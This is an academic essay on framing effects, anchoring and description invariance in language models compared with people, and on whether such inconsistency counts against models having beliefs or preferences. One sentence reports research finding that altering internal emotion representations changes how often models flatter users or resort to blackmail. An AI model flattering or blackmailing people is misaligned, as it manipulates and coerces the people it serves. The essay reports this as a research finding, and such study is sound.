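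Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found this combination within the same models. They asked 12 models to choose between investments, each with an expected return and a level of risk, and to answer with a single token. Where possible, they used the scores that determine each token's probability to measure which option a model favoured and how strongly. The models nearly always ranked an investment higher if it offered a better return at lower risk, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. All 12 were risk-averse, to different degrees.

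The strength of the models' preferences was much less stable. It changed when Buchanan and Foster moved an option to a different position or added a third investment worse than the other two. If a model favours A over B by two to one, adding an inferior option C should leave that ratio unchanged. These shifts changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent. This fits the suggestion that option order mainly decides near-ties, at least for investments with clearly stated returns and risks.

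Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched that level. This is good evidence that their method measures something real about how a model chooses. Overall, their results support the view that these models have stable rankings, but not the stronger claim that a single utility function captures how much they value each option.

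### Missing tests with bets and anchors

The classic test of procedure invariance, in which a model would choose between a P bet and a $ bet and then price each one, is hard to find in the research on language models from 2025 and 2026. The test could also be misleading if both bets pay the same on average, because a reasoning model could calculate this and name the same price for both. Its consistency would then come from arithmetic, and might disappear for goods such as a holiday or a painting, which have no formula for their value.

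There is more research on anchoring, but most of it concerns factual estimates. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 estimated the length of a string of characters after reading an unrelated low or high number, and the number had no apparent effect. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that hints containing a high or low number consistently shifted the answers of stronger GPT models in the same direction as the hint.

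Whether a model follows an anchor seems to depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that models resisted anchors when they were confident, even if they were wrong, and followed them when they were unsure, even if their original answer was right. This would make sense if anchors mainly affect answers to which the model already gives almost equal probability. The finding also suggests that prices should be easy to anchor, because a model often has no definite price to be confident about.

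The closest work on prices uses simulated negotiations. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) measured how much worse a model did as a buyer when the seller opened with an anchoring price, and found no clear relationship between this effect and the personality the prompt gave the buyer. But a seller's opening price is a clue to what the seller will accept, so a buyer who takes it into account isn't making the same mistake as a student who offers more for a keyboard because of a social security number.

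Tests of whether irrelevant numbers change a model's valuations are as hard to find as tests with the two bets. One would be easy to run. An experimenter could give one model every pair of digits from 00 to 99, each in a separate conversation, and compare its prices for a keyboard. Unlike the keyboard experiment, this could show how much different numbers change the same individual's price.

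## Methods for comparing people with language models

GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 62 percentage points less often when outbreaks, storms and similar scenarios were described in terms of losses instead of gains. In large studies of the disease problem, the gap for people is 20 to 30 points. These figures come from different scenarios and procedures, so they are only a rough guide to whether people or models are more sensitive to wording. A fairer comparison would give both the same task and measure how much their answers vary when the same question is repeated.

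### The same changes and the same ways to answer

Researchers sometimes guess how people would respond instead of testing them. In 2022 Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick found that models could judge whether one sentence follows from another about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with proper ones. They took this as a sign that models don't use instructions as people do. Webson, Loo and colleagues tested people too in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023). When a remark about Middle English grammar replaced the instruction, people were right 79% of the time and four models between 67% and 83%. The guess that people would respond differently from models was correct only for misleading instructions, where people did the task described and most of the models, all now outdated, tended to carry on with the usual one.

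*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with people using 2,578 pairs of survey questions. Some pairs differed in a way known to shift people's answers, such as the order of the options. Others differed only in typos or scrambled letters, which people supposedly ignore. No model matched the human pattern for all five biases, and the typos and scrambled letters affected every model.

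But nobody put these questions to people. Tjuatja and colleagues took their evidence about people from earlier research, so they could compare the direction of a shift but not its size. The research they cite on typos is about recognising words with rearranged letters, not about answering surveys.

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested how people and language models responded to the same changes in instructions. Five open models and people recruited online rated how offensive a text was or classified its emotion, using ten versions of the instructions for each task. Each person saw only one version per task. Changing the set of labels or their format shifted the answers of both people and models. Typos and reversed label order affected people less than models.

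Two features of this design could distort the comparison, in opposite directions. Li and colleagues picked six of the ten versions by how much they changed the models' answers, including those with the largest effects, which could make the models look more sensitive than people. Each combination of text and instructions also had ten human answers but 100 from each model. Samples of ten differ by chance more than samples of 100, so people would look too sensitive unless the analysis corrected for this.

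People and models also need the same response options. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) used the same vignettes in the same language for both. It also showed the models the rating scale with its labels reversed, because models can favour an option for its position. People can favour one end of a scale too, so ideally they would also see both versions.

Another problem is that models don't always pick one of the listed options. Tjuatja and colleagues repeated each question until the model did, and left out GPT-4 because it rarely did. People without an opinion can usually skip a survey question. If experimenters press only the models to answer, the models may contradict themselves in cases where people would have avoided it by not answering.

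Even studies that test both people and language models often treat them differently. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, students opened one information card at a time and could stop at any time, while the models had to name all their cards before reading any. Ge and colleagues offered people and models the same gambles but didn't ask people for every kind of explanation they asked models for.

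### Famous problems and new ones

Lin warns that a model's training data may contain a test question or a close paraphrase of it. The model's answer may then reflect text about that question in the training data rather than how the model would respond to a new question.

Ge and colleagues altered well-known gambles to try to keep models from recognising them. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000. Ge and colleagues changed the amounts to $5,000 and $3,500. A model could easily recognise the resemblance, so small changes to the numbers are a weak safeguard.

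A better test would pair the famous problem with several new ones that have the same structure but different stories and numbers. Some of the new stories should also put lives at risk. If a model's gap is 60 points on the famous problem and 15 on the new ones, recall probably explains most of the difference.

Another check is to change the problem so that the textbook answer becomes a bad one. Suppose the certain programme still saves 200 of 600 people, but the gamble now has a 95% chance of saving everyone. A model that still chooses the certain programme under the gain wording is probably repeating what it learned about the original problem. The experimenter should also give this version to people, to confirm that few of them make the same choice. Some participants will know the original from a psychology course, so it is worth asking afterwards whether they recognised it.

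### How often answers change when the question doesn't

A group's choices can look very stable even when its members often change theirs. In a study published in 1994, the economists John Hey and Chris Orme gave 80 people the same 100 choices between gambles on two occasions, and about a quarter of the answers changed. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) describes a similar experiment with 91 pairs of gambles. Individuals often changed their choices, but the more popular gamble changed in only four pairs because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

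Plain questions about attitudes have the same problem. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) used a US survey that asked people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. Of the 3,712 people who answered both times, 41% changed their answer, though only 7.5% moved by two or more levels on the four-level scale. The 2008 financial crisis came between the interviews, so some of these people had probably changed their minds for good reason.

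In the disease problem, 28% of Princeton students switched programmes. This is hardly more than the noise baseline from Hey and Orme's experiment, where a quarter of answers changed although the wording stayed the same. Only the direction of the students' switches shows that the wording affected them.

Repeating each prompt gives a baseline for how much a model's answers vary when the wording stays the same. Camuffo and colleagues ran five wordings of one question 20 times each. The variance between the wordings' averages was about 32 times what run-to-run variation alone would produce, so chance can't explain the differences.

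Suppose a model chooses the safe option with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other. Two runs with different wordings disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. For two runs with the same wording, the probability is $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, an average of $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$. Subtracting this baseline leaves

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - p(1-p) - q(1-q) = (p-q)^2$$

The extra disagreement caused by the wording is therefore the square of the gap between $p$ and $q$. If $p$ is 90% and $q$ is 70%, runs with different wordings disagree 34% of the time, and runs with the same wording disagree 30% of the time on average, so a 20-point gap adds only 4 points of disagreement. Counting changed answers is a poor way to detect modest effects, and reporting the 34% without the 30% makes the effect look much larger than it is.

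An experimenter could get a comparable baseline for people by giving some participants the same wording twice and others both wordings. But people recognise an identical question more easily than a reworded one, so they may repeat their first answer more often, which would make the baseline rate of changed answers too low. A model's baseline depends instead on the temperature setting. Li and colleagues report that commercial models accessed over the internet can vary between runs even at temperature 0.

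### How many people would switch?

In the 1981 experiment, 72% of one group chose the sure option under the gain wording and 22% of another group chose it under the loss wording. Assume that the groups were alike and that everyone had a fixed answer to each wording. There are then four kinds of people, and the published percentages allow different mixtures of them:

| What the person would choose | Fewest switchers | Most switchers |
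|---|---|---|
| Sure option under both wordings | 22% | 0% |
| Sure option only under gain wording | 50% | 72% |
| Sure option only under loss wording | 0% | 22% |
| Gamble under both wordings | 28% | 6% |
| **Total who would switch** | **50%** | **94%** |

To derive these limits, let $a$ be the share who would choose the sure option under both wordings, $b$ the share who would choose it only under the gain wording, and $c$ the share who would choose it only under the loss wording. Then $a + b = 0.72$ and $a + c = 0.22$, so $b - c = 0.50$. The share who would switch is

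$$b + c = 0.50 + 2c$$

Since $a$ can't be negative, $c$ must lie between 0 and 0.22, and the share who would switch lies between 50% and 94%. For any two percentages $p$ and $q$, the limits are

$$|p-q| \;\le\; \text{share who would switch} \;\le\; \min(p+q,\; 2-p-q)$$

The top of the range is implausible because it requires 22% of people to switch in the opposite direction to most others. At Princeton, 7% did. If 7% also did in 1981, 64% would have switched in total. All of these figures also have sampling error, which is about 10 points either way for the 50-point gap.

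If people can give different answers to the same question each time they are asked, there may be no fixed share who would switch when the wording changes. In the extreme case, every student might have had a 72% chance of choosing the sure option under one wording and a 22% chance under the other. A student's answers to the two wordings would then differ 62% of the time, but two answers to the same wording would also differ 37% of the time, averaged across the two wordings.

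This extreme case is normal for a model, because the 72% and 22% would be one system's answer probabilities. A mixture can still appear when researchers average over many scenarios, since loss wording may make a model gamble more in some and less in others. They can check for this by reporting each scenario separately.

### Comparing frames with paraphrases

A gain wording and a loss wording differ in phrasing as well as frame, and a model might have responded differently to other sentences with the same meaning. The solution is to write many paraphrases of each and treat them as a sample of the possible wordings, just as the participants in an experiment are a sample of people.

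Extra runs can't replace extra paraphrases. Suppose the percentage choosing the safe option varies between paraphrases with a standard deviation $\sigma$. With $k$ paraphrases of each frame and $n$ runs of each paraphrase, the standard error of the gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

If $\sigma$ is 15 points and $p$ is about 50%, then 1,000 runs of a single wording per frame give a standard error of 21 points. Spreading those runs over ten paraphrases reduces it to 7 points. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing* used three versions of its original scenarios, and its authors note that their margins of error mainly cover variation between runs, not uncertainty about new wordings.

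A useful way to summarise the results would be to divide the gap between frames by the spread among paraphrases within a frame:

$$R = \frac{|\bar{g} - \bar{l}|}{\sqrt{s^2 - e^2}}$$

Here $\bar{g}$ and $\bar{l}$ are the average percentages choosing the safe option under gain and loss wording, $s^2$ is the variance among paraphrases, averaged over the two frames, and $e^2$ is the part of that variance expected from having a limited number of runs. The following invented results are for two models, with 1,000 runs of each paraphrase:

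| Model and frame | Safe choices for five paraphrases | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, gain | 82%, 78%, 85%, 79%, 81% | 81% |
| Model A, loss | 50%, 54%, 47%, 52%, 52% | 51% |
| Model B, gain | 95%, 60%, 88%, 72%, 90% | 81% |
| Model B, loss | 20%, 75%, 45%, 70%, 45% | 51% |

Both models have a gap of 30 points. For model A, $s^2$ is 7.25 and $e^2$ is about 2, so the spread is 2.3 points and the ratio of gap to spread is about 13. For model B, $s^2$ is about 352, the spread is 18.7 points and the ratio is 1.6. An experimenter who tested model B with only the first paraphrase of each frame would find a gap of 75 points, and one who used only the second would find a gap of 15 points in the opposite direction.

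A high ratio means that switching between gains and losses affects the model far more than ordinary rewording does, as expected from a framing effect. A ratio of about 1 or less means that the frame matters no more than ordinary rewording, so the model may be generally unstable rather than sensitive to gains and losses.

The ratio of the gap to the spread can mislead if reported alone. A model with a 1-point gap and a 0.1-point spread has a ratio of 10, although its answers hardly change. Researchers should therefore also report the gap and the spread. If the spread is no larger than chance would produce with that number of runs, they can't calculate a meaningful ratio.

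The same calculation would work for people if a different group answered each paraphrase. The Many Labs project had enough participants to do this for the disease problem, but gave them all the same question. Without such data, nobody can say whether people's ratio is closer to model A's or model B's.

### When a gap is too small to matter

Statistical significance depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the gap, so a 1-point gap over many runs can be significant when a large gap over few runs is not. Researchers who want to show that wording hardly matters should therefore decide in advance what size of gap they would ignore, then check whether the whole margin of error around the measured gap falls below that size.

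*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing* set this limit at 10 points. GPT-4.1 passed with four cards, because its gap was 4 points and the 95% interval ended at 9.4. GPT-4o's result was inconclusive, because its gap was 6 points but its interval went above 10. The 6-point difference among students who opened four cards was also inconclusive, with an interval from −6 to 17. Gaines's failed replication would be inconclusive by this standard too, because its margin of error allowed a gap of up to about 13 points.

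The choice of limit matters a lot. Of the 24 combinations of model and card limit, none had an interval entirely within 5 points of zero, two had one within 10 points and six had one within 15. A strict limit also requires a lot of data. If people or a model split evenly under both wordings, it takes almost 200 answers per wording to bring the margin of error below 10 points.

### How people respond to format changes

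Survey researchers have studied how people respond to some of the question changes that affect models. People tend to favour early options when they read a list and later ones when they hear it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes these effects as generally modest. In the paper's tests, models answered as members of various social groups, and reversing the answer scale moved their average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. The comparison is indirect because the human results come from other surveys.

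Changes of wording can have large effects on people's answers. In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, 46% of one group of Americans said that the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 62% of a similar group said that it should not allow them. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Braun that tested models on 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts. In English, the models leaned towards "no", the opposite of the human tendency. But the models were classifying texts, whereas the human tendency is best known from questions about opinions.

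Wording has less influence on people with firm opinions. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models by checking whether wording had more effect on questions where a model's answers varied more between runs. They found no such relationship in seven of the nine models and only a weak one in the other two. If newer models gave the same result, it would count against the idea that wording mainly matters when a model is almost evenly split between answers.

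For many of the prompt changes that affect models most, human data are missing or hard to find. Li and colleagues' experiment is some of the best evidence on typos and label order, but it covers only two text-classification tasks. There seem to be no comparable tests of whether people's moral choices change when "Case 1" becomes "(A)", or whether their political opinions change when a survey asks for their "thoughts" instead of their "view". Most people would probably give the same answer, apart from the usual variation when people answer a question twice. An online survey could test this cheaply, with some participants answering the identical question twice to measure that variation.

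## Whether attitudes require invariance to description

Better experiments could establish exactly how much people and models change their answers with the wording, but not how much change is compatible with having an attitude. That depends on what an attitude is, and some philosophical theories of attitudes allow much more inconsistency than others.

### What theories of attitudes demand

Interpretationists, most famously Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, think that someone has beliefs and desires if those beliefs and desires explain their behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain that this view requires only the right overall pattern of behaviour, not any particular kind of internal state. Davidson argued that an interpreter has to assume that a person's beliefs are mostly true and mostly fit together, because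 otherwise she couldn't make sense of any of them. A person who reverses on the disease problem but otherwise makes sense easily meets this standard, though someone whose answers never fit together would not.

Dennett treated belief more openly as a matter of degree. In 1991 he compared it to a printed pattern of black bars with random specks added. A few specks leave the pattern easy to see, but enough of them destroy it. On this view, a model that changes its advice in a fifth of cases may have a noisy preference, while one that changes it in two-thirds may have little or no preference. Framing effects are systematic, though, unlike the specks. An observer who knows that a prompt has loss wording can predict the advice better, but that prediction relies partly on the wording instead of on the preference alone.

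One version of the theory seems to require complete invariance. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. In the disease problem, any act that leaves exactly 200 survivors also leaves 400 dead, so nobody who believes the story could desire one without the other. A common response is to divide the mind into fragments that guide behaviour in different situations. One fragment might respond to talk of survival and another to talk of death. This fits the evidence, but with enough fragments it could fit any other set of answers too.

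Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of tendencies. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that a believer has to match a stereotype closely enough, and that some people are in between believing and not believing. In one of his examples, a driver has read that a bridge is closed and would tell you so, but keeps heading for it out of habit. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the driver believes the bridge is closed. He could say the same about whether someone prefers the certain programme when her choice depends on the wording. His proposal for language models is stricter about answers to direct questions. Its behavioural part, quoted in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024), requires that a model "consistently outputs P or text strings of similar content" when asked about P.

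Representationalism, which Jerry Fodor defended, is the theory that tolerates the most inconsistency. It holds that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content, which affects behaviour in the way that beliefs do. Fodor thought of these representations as sentences in a language of thought, so a physician could store "90% survive" without storing "10% die". Even a single stored sentence could lead to different answers, depending on what happens between memory and speech. A representationalist can explain away any inconsistency like this, so she needs evidence for the representation besides the answers.

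### Constructed and discovered preferences

These theories leave open whether a preference exists before anyone asks about it. Slovic argued in a 1995 review of preference reversals that people often construct a preference when they have to answer, from whatever the question makes prominent. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the alternatives in 1990 with three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. If preferences are like the third umpire's calls, a change of wording doesn't distort them, because no preference existed before the question was asked.

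The economist Charles Plott replied in 1996 that people discover their preferences through experience. On his account, people's first choices in an unfamiliar situation are impulsive, but with practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices come to reflect what they wanted all along. Framing effects and preference reversals would then mostly be mistakes that people make when they are inexperienced.

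Both views predict that people become more consistent with practice, so greater consistency isn't evidence for either one over the other. A better test is whether people who start from different wordings or anchors end up with the same answer, as they should if they are discovering a preference, or whether each group settles on a different one, as may happen if they are constructing it. The auctions for unpleasant noises favour construction, since bids converged within each group but the differences between groups persisted. The repeated markets for bets gave mixed results, and physicians and intelligence agents showed framing effects despite their professional experience. Plott's account probably fits frequent purchases, where people find out whether they were right, much better than it fits programmes for a disease they will never face.

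A language model normally can't discover a preference over many conversations, because it starts each one in the same state, but it can construct an attitude within a conversation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. But probabilities given after one piece of reasoning also helped predict decisions made after another, so the reasoning didn't create the whole belief.

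### Criteria proposed for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal state of a model a belief. Each is a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and probability, and doesn't change when a sentence changes but its meaning stays the same.
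- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
- Use: it guides what the model writes.

Of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief, coherence comes closest to description invariance. A model that represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. They expect a model to be coherent enough for talk of beliefs to be useful, but not perfectly coherent, since people aren't either. The standard applies to the model's representations rather than its answers. A model could represent both sentences identically and still answer differently because of some later step.

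Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because they think behaviour offers little evidence. Models can't receive the money that experimenters use to make people's bets sincere, and in 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that models didn't plan for the long term. The second reason is weaker now, since Goldstein and Levinstein point to systems that carry out long tasks with code editors and web browsers, which gives an observer many more actions to explain.

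The criteria are harder to apply to preferences. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to internal representations of emotion and finds that the use criterion has the best support, because altering the representations changes how often models flatter users or resort to blackmail. Coherence has partial support, uniformity isn't established, and accuracy has no direct equivalent for emotions. Preferences aren't true or false either, so coherence has to count for more, and framing effects are failures of coherence.

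*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* objects that the four criteria can't distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating something as true for a practical purpose. A lawyer can accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs change with the evidence, while acceptance also changes with the setting and the stakes. Testing for invariance can therefore also help distinguish the two. If a model affirms a claim only when playing a certain role, it has at most accepted the claim. The distinction is less clear if beliefs can be fragmented, because then they vary with the setting too.

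Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether models have to be coherent. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster can't be, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues argue that these norms don't apply to a model trained only to predict text either, because the text contradicts itself and a faithful model of it should too. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make a model's internal states aim at truth, and states with that aim should not contradict each other. They concede that human raters reward what they think is true, which may differ from what is true.

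If Hofweber and colleagues are right, contradictory answers from a chatbot could be failures of rationality, which are possible only for something that has beliefs. The contradictions could also be left over from training on contradictory text, and Hofweber and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell which explanation is correct.

They also define how strongly a model believes a claim $p$. After the question "Is it the case that $p$?", let $as(p)$ be the total probability of answers that agree and $ds(p)$ the total probability of answers that disagree. The strength of the belief, or credence, is

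$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose a model agrees that a bridge is safe with probability 0.6, disagrees with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question. On Hofweber and colleagues' definition, its credence is 0.75, the probability that it agrees divided by the probability that it either agrees or disagrees. If it is equally likely to agree and disagree when asked whether the bridge is *not* safe, its credence in that is 0.5. The two credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.25. Hofweber and colleagues count this against the model's rationality but not against its having credences. That seems reasonable for a mismatch of this size, but their definition depends on a single wording of the question. If "Is it true that the bridge is safe?" gave 0.3, it would be arbitrary to call 0.75 the model's credence.

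Behavioural definitions avoid this by using many questions. Ward and colleagues score a trait, such as truthfulness, over a set of prompts, and say a model has the trait to the extent that its scores are close together. The result applies only to the kinds of prompts in the set.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* used a more demanding test, with 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. Some prompts gave the same decision rule in three ways. A model might have to test a patient if the chance of disease is above one-third, or treat a missed case as twice as bad as an unnecessary test, or take a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. The bet is worth taking when

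$$2p > 1 - p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

so all three call for the same decisions from anyone who cares only about averages. Weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B, often wanted a higher probability before they would take the bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models compared in detail, was largely free of this effect.

For the most capable models, a single number inferred for each case predicts the order of pairs of outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models may also have had one underlying estimate that each wording converted into decisions on a different scale, much as two thermometers can rank days in the same order but show different temperatures. These results are good evidence that a system can have something like a belief without passing a strict test of invariance. As the paper acknowledges, a sceptic could accept every result and still deny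 that the number is a belief.

### The parity argument, premise by premise

According to the parity argument, violations of invariance can't show that models lack attitudes, because people violate invariance and still have attitudes. Goldstein and Levinstein use similar reasoning against the claim that models only match statistical patterns. They point out that human thought also involves a lot of pattern matching, and nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing.

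There is strong evidence for the first premise, that people violate both kinds of invariance, but a critic can reply that people are less unstable than models. This is usually true on the disease problem, and the fact that people are also unstable can't excuse a model that is twice as unstable. But people also do badly when they have to both price bets and choose between them.

The critic may add that people are unstable only on some questions, which is true and important. People don't need careful wording to prefer more survivors to fewer. But models are also steadier on some questions than others, such as choices between clearly better and clearly worse investments. If stability on such questions supports the claim that people have attitudes, it should also support the claim that models do.

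The second premise, that people still have beliefs and preferences, is ambiguous. It could mean that people have some preferences, which hardly anyone denies, or that they have a preference on the question where their answers conflict. Slovic's view suggests that they often lack one there, which fits the evidence on the disease problem.

The parity argument requires only the weaker reading. For models and students alike, failing the disease problem is evidence against a settled preference between the two programmes, but it doesn't show that they have no preferences at all.

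The third premise is the weakest. It says that if someone can fail a test and still have attitudes, a model's failure doesn't show that it lacks them. This is right if "show" means "prove". Failure can still be evidence, and how much it matters depends on what else we know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that systems with preferences fail a test 30% of the time and systems without them fail 90% of the time. For a model that initially seemed as likely as not to have preferences, a failure lowers the probability to

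$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 25\%$$

We might start out 99.9% confident that a person has attitudes, and the same failure of invariance would lower that only to 99.7%. Because we have a lifetime of other evidence about people, it is consistent to give the failure little weight in people and take it seriously in language models.

The calculation also shows why the kind of test matters. People often fail the disease problem, so failing it is weak evidence against having preferences. Critics can reply that people respond to content, such as the mention of death, while models respond to layout. If systems with preferences almost never changed a moral choice when the label "Case 1" became "(A)", a model that did so would give much stronger evidence that it lacks preferences.

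This reply is strong against Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, whose choices often changed with labels or order. It is weaker as a general claim, because label format also affected how people classified texts, and Jev usually chose the same action when that action's label changed.

Another reply is that people correct themselves. Nobody chose the worse combination once Tversky and Kahneman had added up the paired gambles, and most of Frisch's students wanted to give the same answer to both versions of the disease problem. When people want their answers to agree, that is a good sign that they are trying to express a preference. But it is easier to agree that two answers should match than to decide which to give up, and some people kept reversing their preferences between bets even after losing money.

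Researchers rarely give models the same opportunity. Telling models to work out both the chance of success and the chance of failure made their advice only somewhat more consistent, which suggests that recognizing that the descriptions are equivalent often isn't enough. But the models still saw only one prompt at a time, and nobody asked them to reconcile two conflicting answers. Until someone does, it is unclear whether people and models differ in self-correction, because researchers have asked different things of them.

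### Weaker requirements

If complete invariance is too much to ask, a weaker requirement might do. The table applies four of them, using the evidence from people and models so far:

| Requirement | Person facing the disease problem | Person pricing bets | Conversational model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers vary only within a tolerance | Many fail | Many fail, by a wide margin | Usually fails on gains and losses | Often fails when giving advice |
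| Answers match when the subject recognises the equivalence | No clear failure, since most people seem to miss it | Unclear, though some reverse even after losing money | Unclear, since it can't compare separate conversations | Unclear, though it can write out both descriptions |
| Answers match after reflection | Most accept that they should | Some stop reversing, others don't | Not properly tested | Thinking seems to help, but not always |
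| Answers match within a limited domain | Passes on whether fewer deaths are better | Mostly passes if only choices count | Passes on clearly better investments | Passes where a calculation settles the answer |

Each requirement has a weakness. The right tolerance depends on the purpose, since a 10-point gap may not matter in casual conversation but may matter a great deal in a hospital. A system that never noticed any equivalence would never fail the requirement about recognised equivalences. Reflection may create the preference it is supposed to reveal. A researcher who chooses a limited domain after seeing the answers can narrow it until the answers agree.

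A combined standard works better. The researcher names the attitude and the range of questions in advance, sets a tolerance for inconsistent answers, and checks whether the subject treats a conflict as something to resolve once it is pointed out. By this standard, a typical participant in the disease problem wants fewer people to die but may have no preference between the programmes. This description is sensible, and a researcher could judge a model in the same way, one attitude at a time.

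### Why invariance is not sufficient

A pocket calculator always gives the same answer to 200 ÷ 600 and 1 ÷ 3, and to 600 − 400 and 200, whatever the numbers stand for. It is more consistent across equivalent descriptions than any human participant, but it has no attitude toward the 600 patients, so invariance is not sufficient for having an attitude.

A model can score well for coherence while ignoring the question. *JevBench* (2026), a test of whether decision models give coherent probabilities, includes a reference model that disregards its input and spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. It scores 89.4 for coherence, though its accuracy is no better than guessing. Raising a real model's temperature moves its coherence score towards 89.4 by making its probabilities more even, without changing its top answer. Ward and colleagues' measure of logical coherence has a similar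 problem. It gives full marks when a model answers "yes" to a premise, the inference and the conclusion, so a program that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. Their separate measure of accuracy would expose such a program.

Even a coherent internal representation may not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a representation of what most Westerners believe would also be logically consistent and stable under rephrasing. Judgments that stay the same across rewordings can also come from a rule about sentences. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested mostly kept rejecting "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" when its wording changed. But their judgments about when a speaker would say such a sentence didn't match their judgments about what a listener should infer from it, and reasoning made the mismatch worse.

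The near-invariant choices of reasoning models raise the same problem. Models such as GPT-5.1 picked the gamble with the higher expected payout whatever the order of the options. They may have wanted the larger payout, or they may have recognised the question as an exercise in multiplying probabilities by prizes. Both explanations predict the same choices however the experimenter words the question.

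To separate them, the experimenter has to change something that ought to matter. Ward and colleagues test for intentions this way. If a user reports a heart attack and the model recommends calling an ambulance, they change the prompt so that an ambulance is already on its way. A model that was trying to get the user an ambulance should now suggest something else, such as taking aspirin. The same method would work with gambles. An experimenter could tell the model that the larger prize will be paid whichever option it picks, and that the other option adds a small bonus. A model that wanted the money would take the bonus, while one that was only doing the exercise might go on multiplying.
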